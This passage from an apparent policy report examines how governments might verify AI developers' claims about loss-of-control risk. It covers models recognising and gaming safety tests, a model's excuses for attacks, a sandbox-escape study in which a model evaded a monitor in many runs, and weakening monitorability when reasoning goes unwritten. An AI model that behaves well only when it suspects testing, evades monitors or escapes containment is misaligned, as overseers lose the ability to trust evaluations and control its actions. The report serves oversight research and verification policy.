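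As an invented example, suppose an institute thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. Its test catches a misaligned model 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and a safe model always passes. A pass would then lower the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If a misaligned model recognised the test and behaved well 90% of the time, the test would catch it only 8% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 9%. Repeating the test would help little if the model recognised it each time from the same clues.

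A failed test is still strong evidence, even if the model believed that the people it attacked were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Mythos 5's invalid excuses for its attacks could make monitoring harder. A model's belief that it is being tested also distorts tests of ability less than tests of intentions. A model might pretend that it can't break into a network, but a successful break-in shows that it can.

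More realistic tests can help. None of the four models Souly and colleagues studied could tell their simulations from real use much better than chance. But those models were older than Mythos 5.2, and newer ones may notice clues that they missed. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. Evaluators could then check whether the model suspected a test without writing it down, or suppress that suspicion and see whether the model behaved worse. Without such access, it warns, governments may soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control. Exposed states would therefore have to ask for more of the access that developers guard most closely.

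Governments could rely less on tests and more on monitors, which are often AI models that watch another model's actions and read its reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

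Researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor could see each model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while no earlier model had reached 15%. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

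Reading a model's reasoning also reveals less when the model can solve problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only manage problems that would take the student about six minutes. A later model might mention being tested less often only because it no longer needs to write the thought down, so a figure below 96% would not necessarily be an improvement. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

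### Requests that present methods could meet

A leading state could already provide prompt incident reports if asked, and the victim could check much of each report against its own records. Confirming that a company had reported every incident would be harder, but outsiders could test the company's search tools and inspect how it stores its logs. The US government may soon have more information to share, because its AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

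Experts given access to a model before its release could also find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They could do the same for an internal model if the company let them test it before connecting it to the internet. AISI has the necessary skills, so the main obstacle is getting permission.

Confirming the total computing power behind every large training run is more ambitious. Inspectors with physical access could probably do it at known data centres, but finding every hidden one would require cooperation between intelligence agencies and control of the chip trade. Governments could start with the declared sites.

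No current method can prove that a model will never escape control. Even the US government and the developers can't produce such proof for their own use, so refusing to give it to Australia would not show that they were hiding anything.
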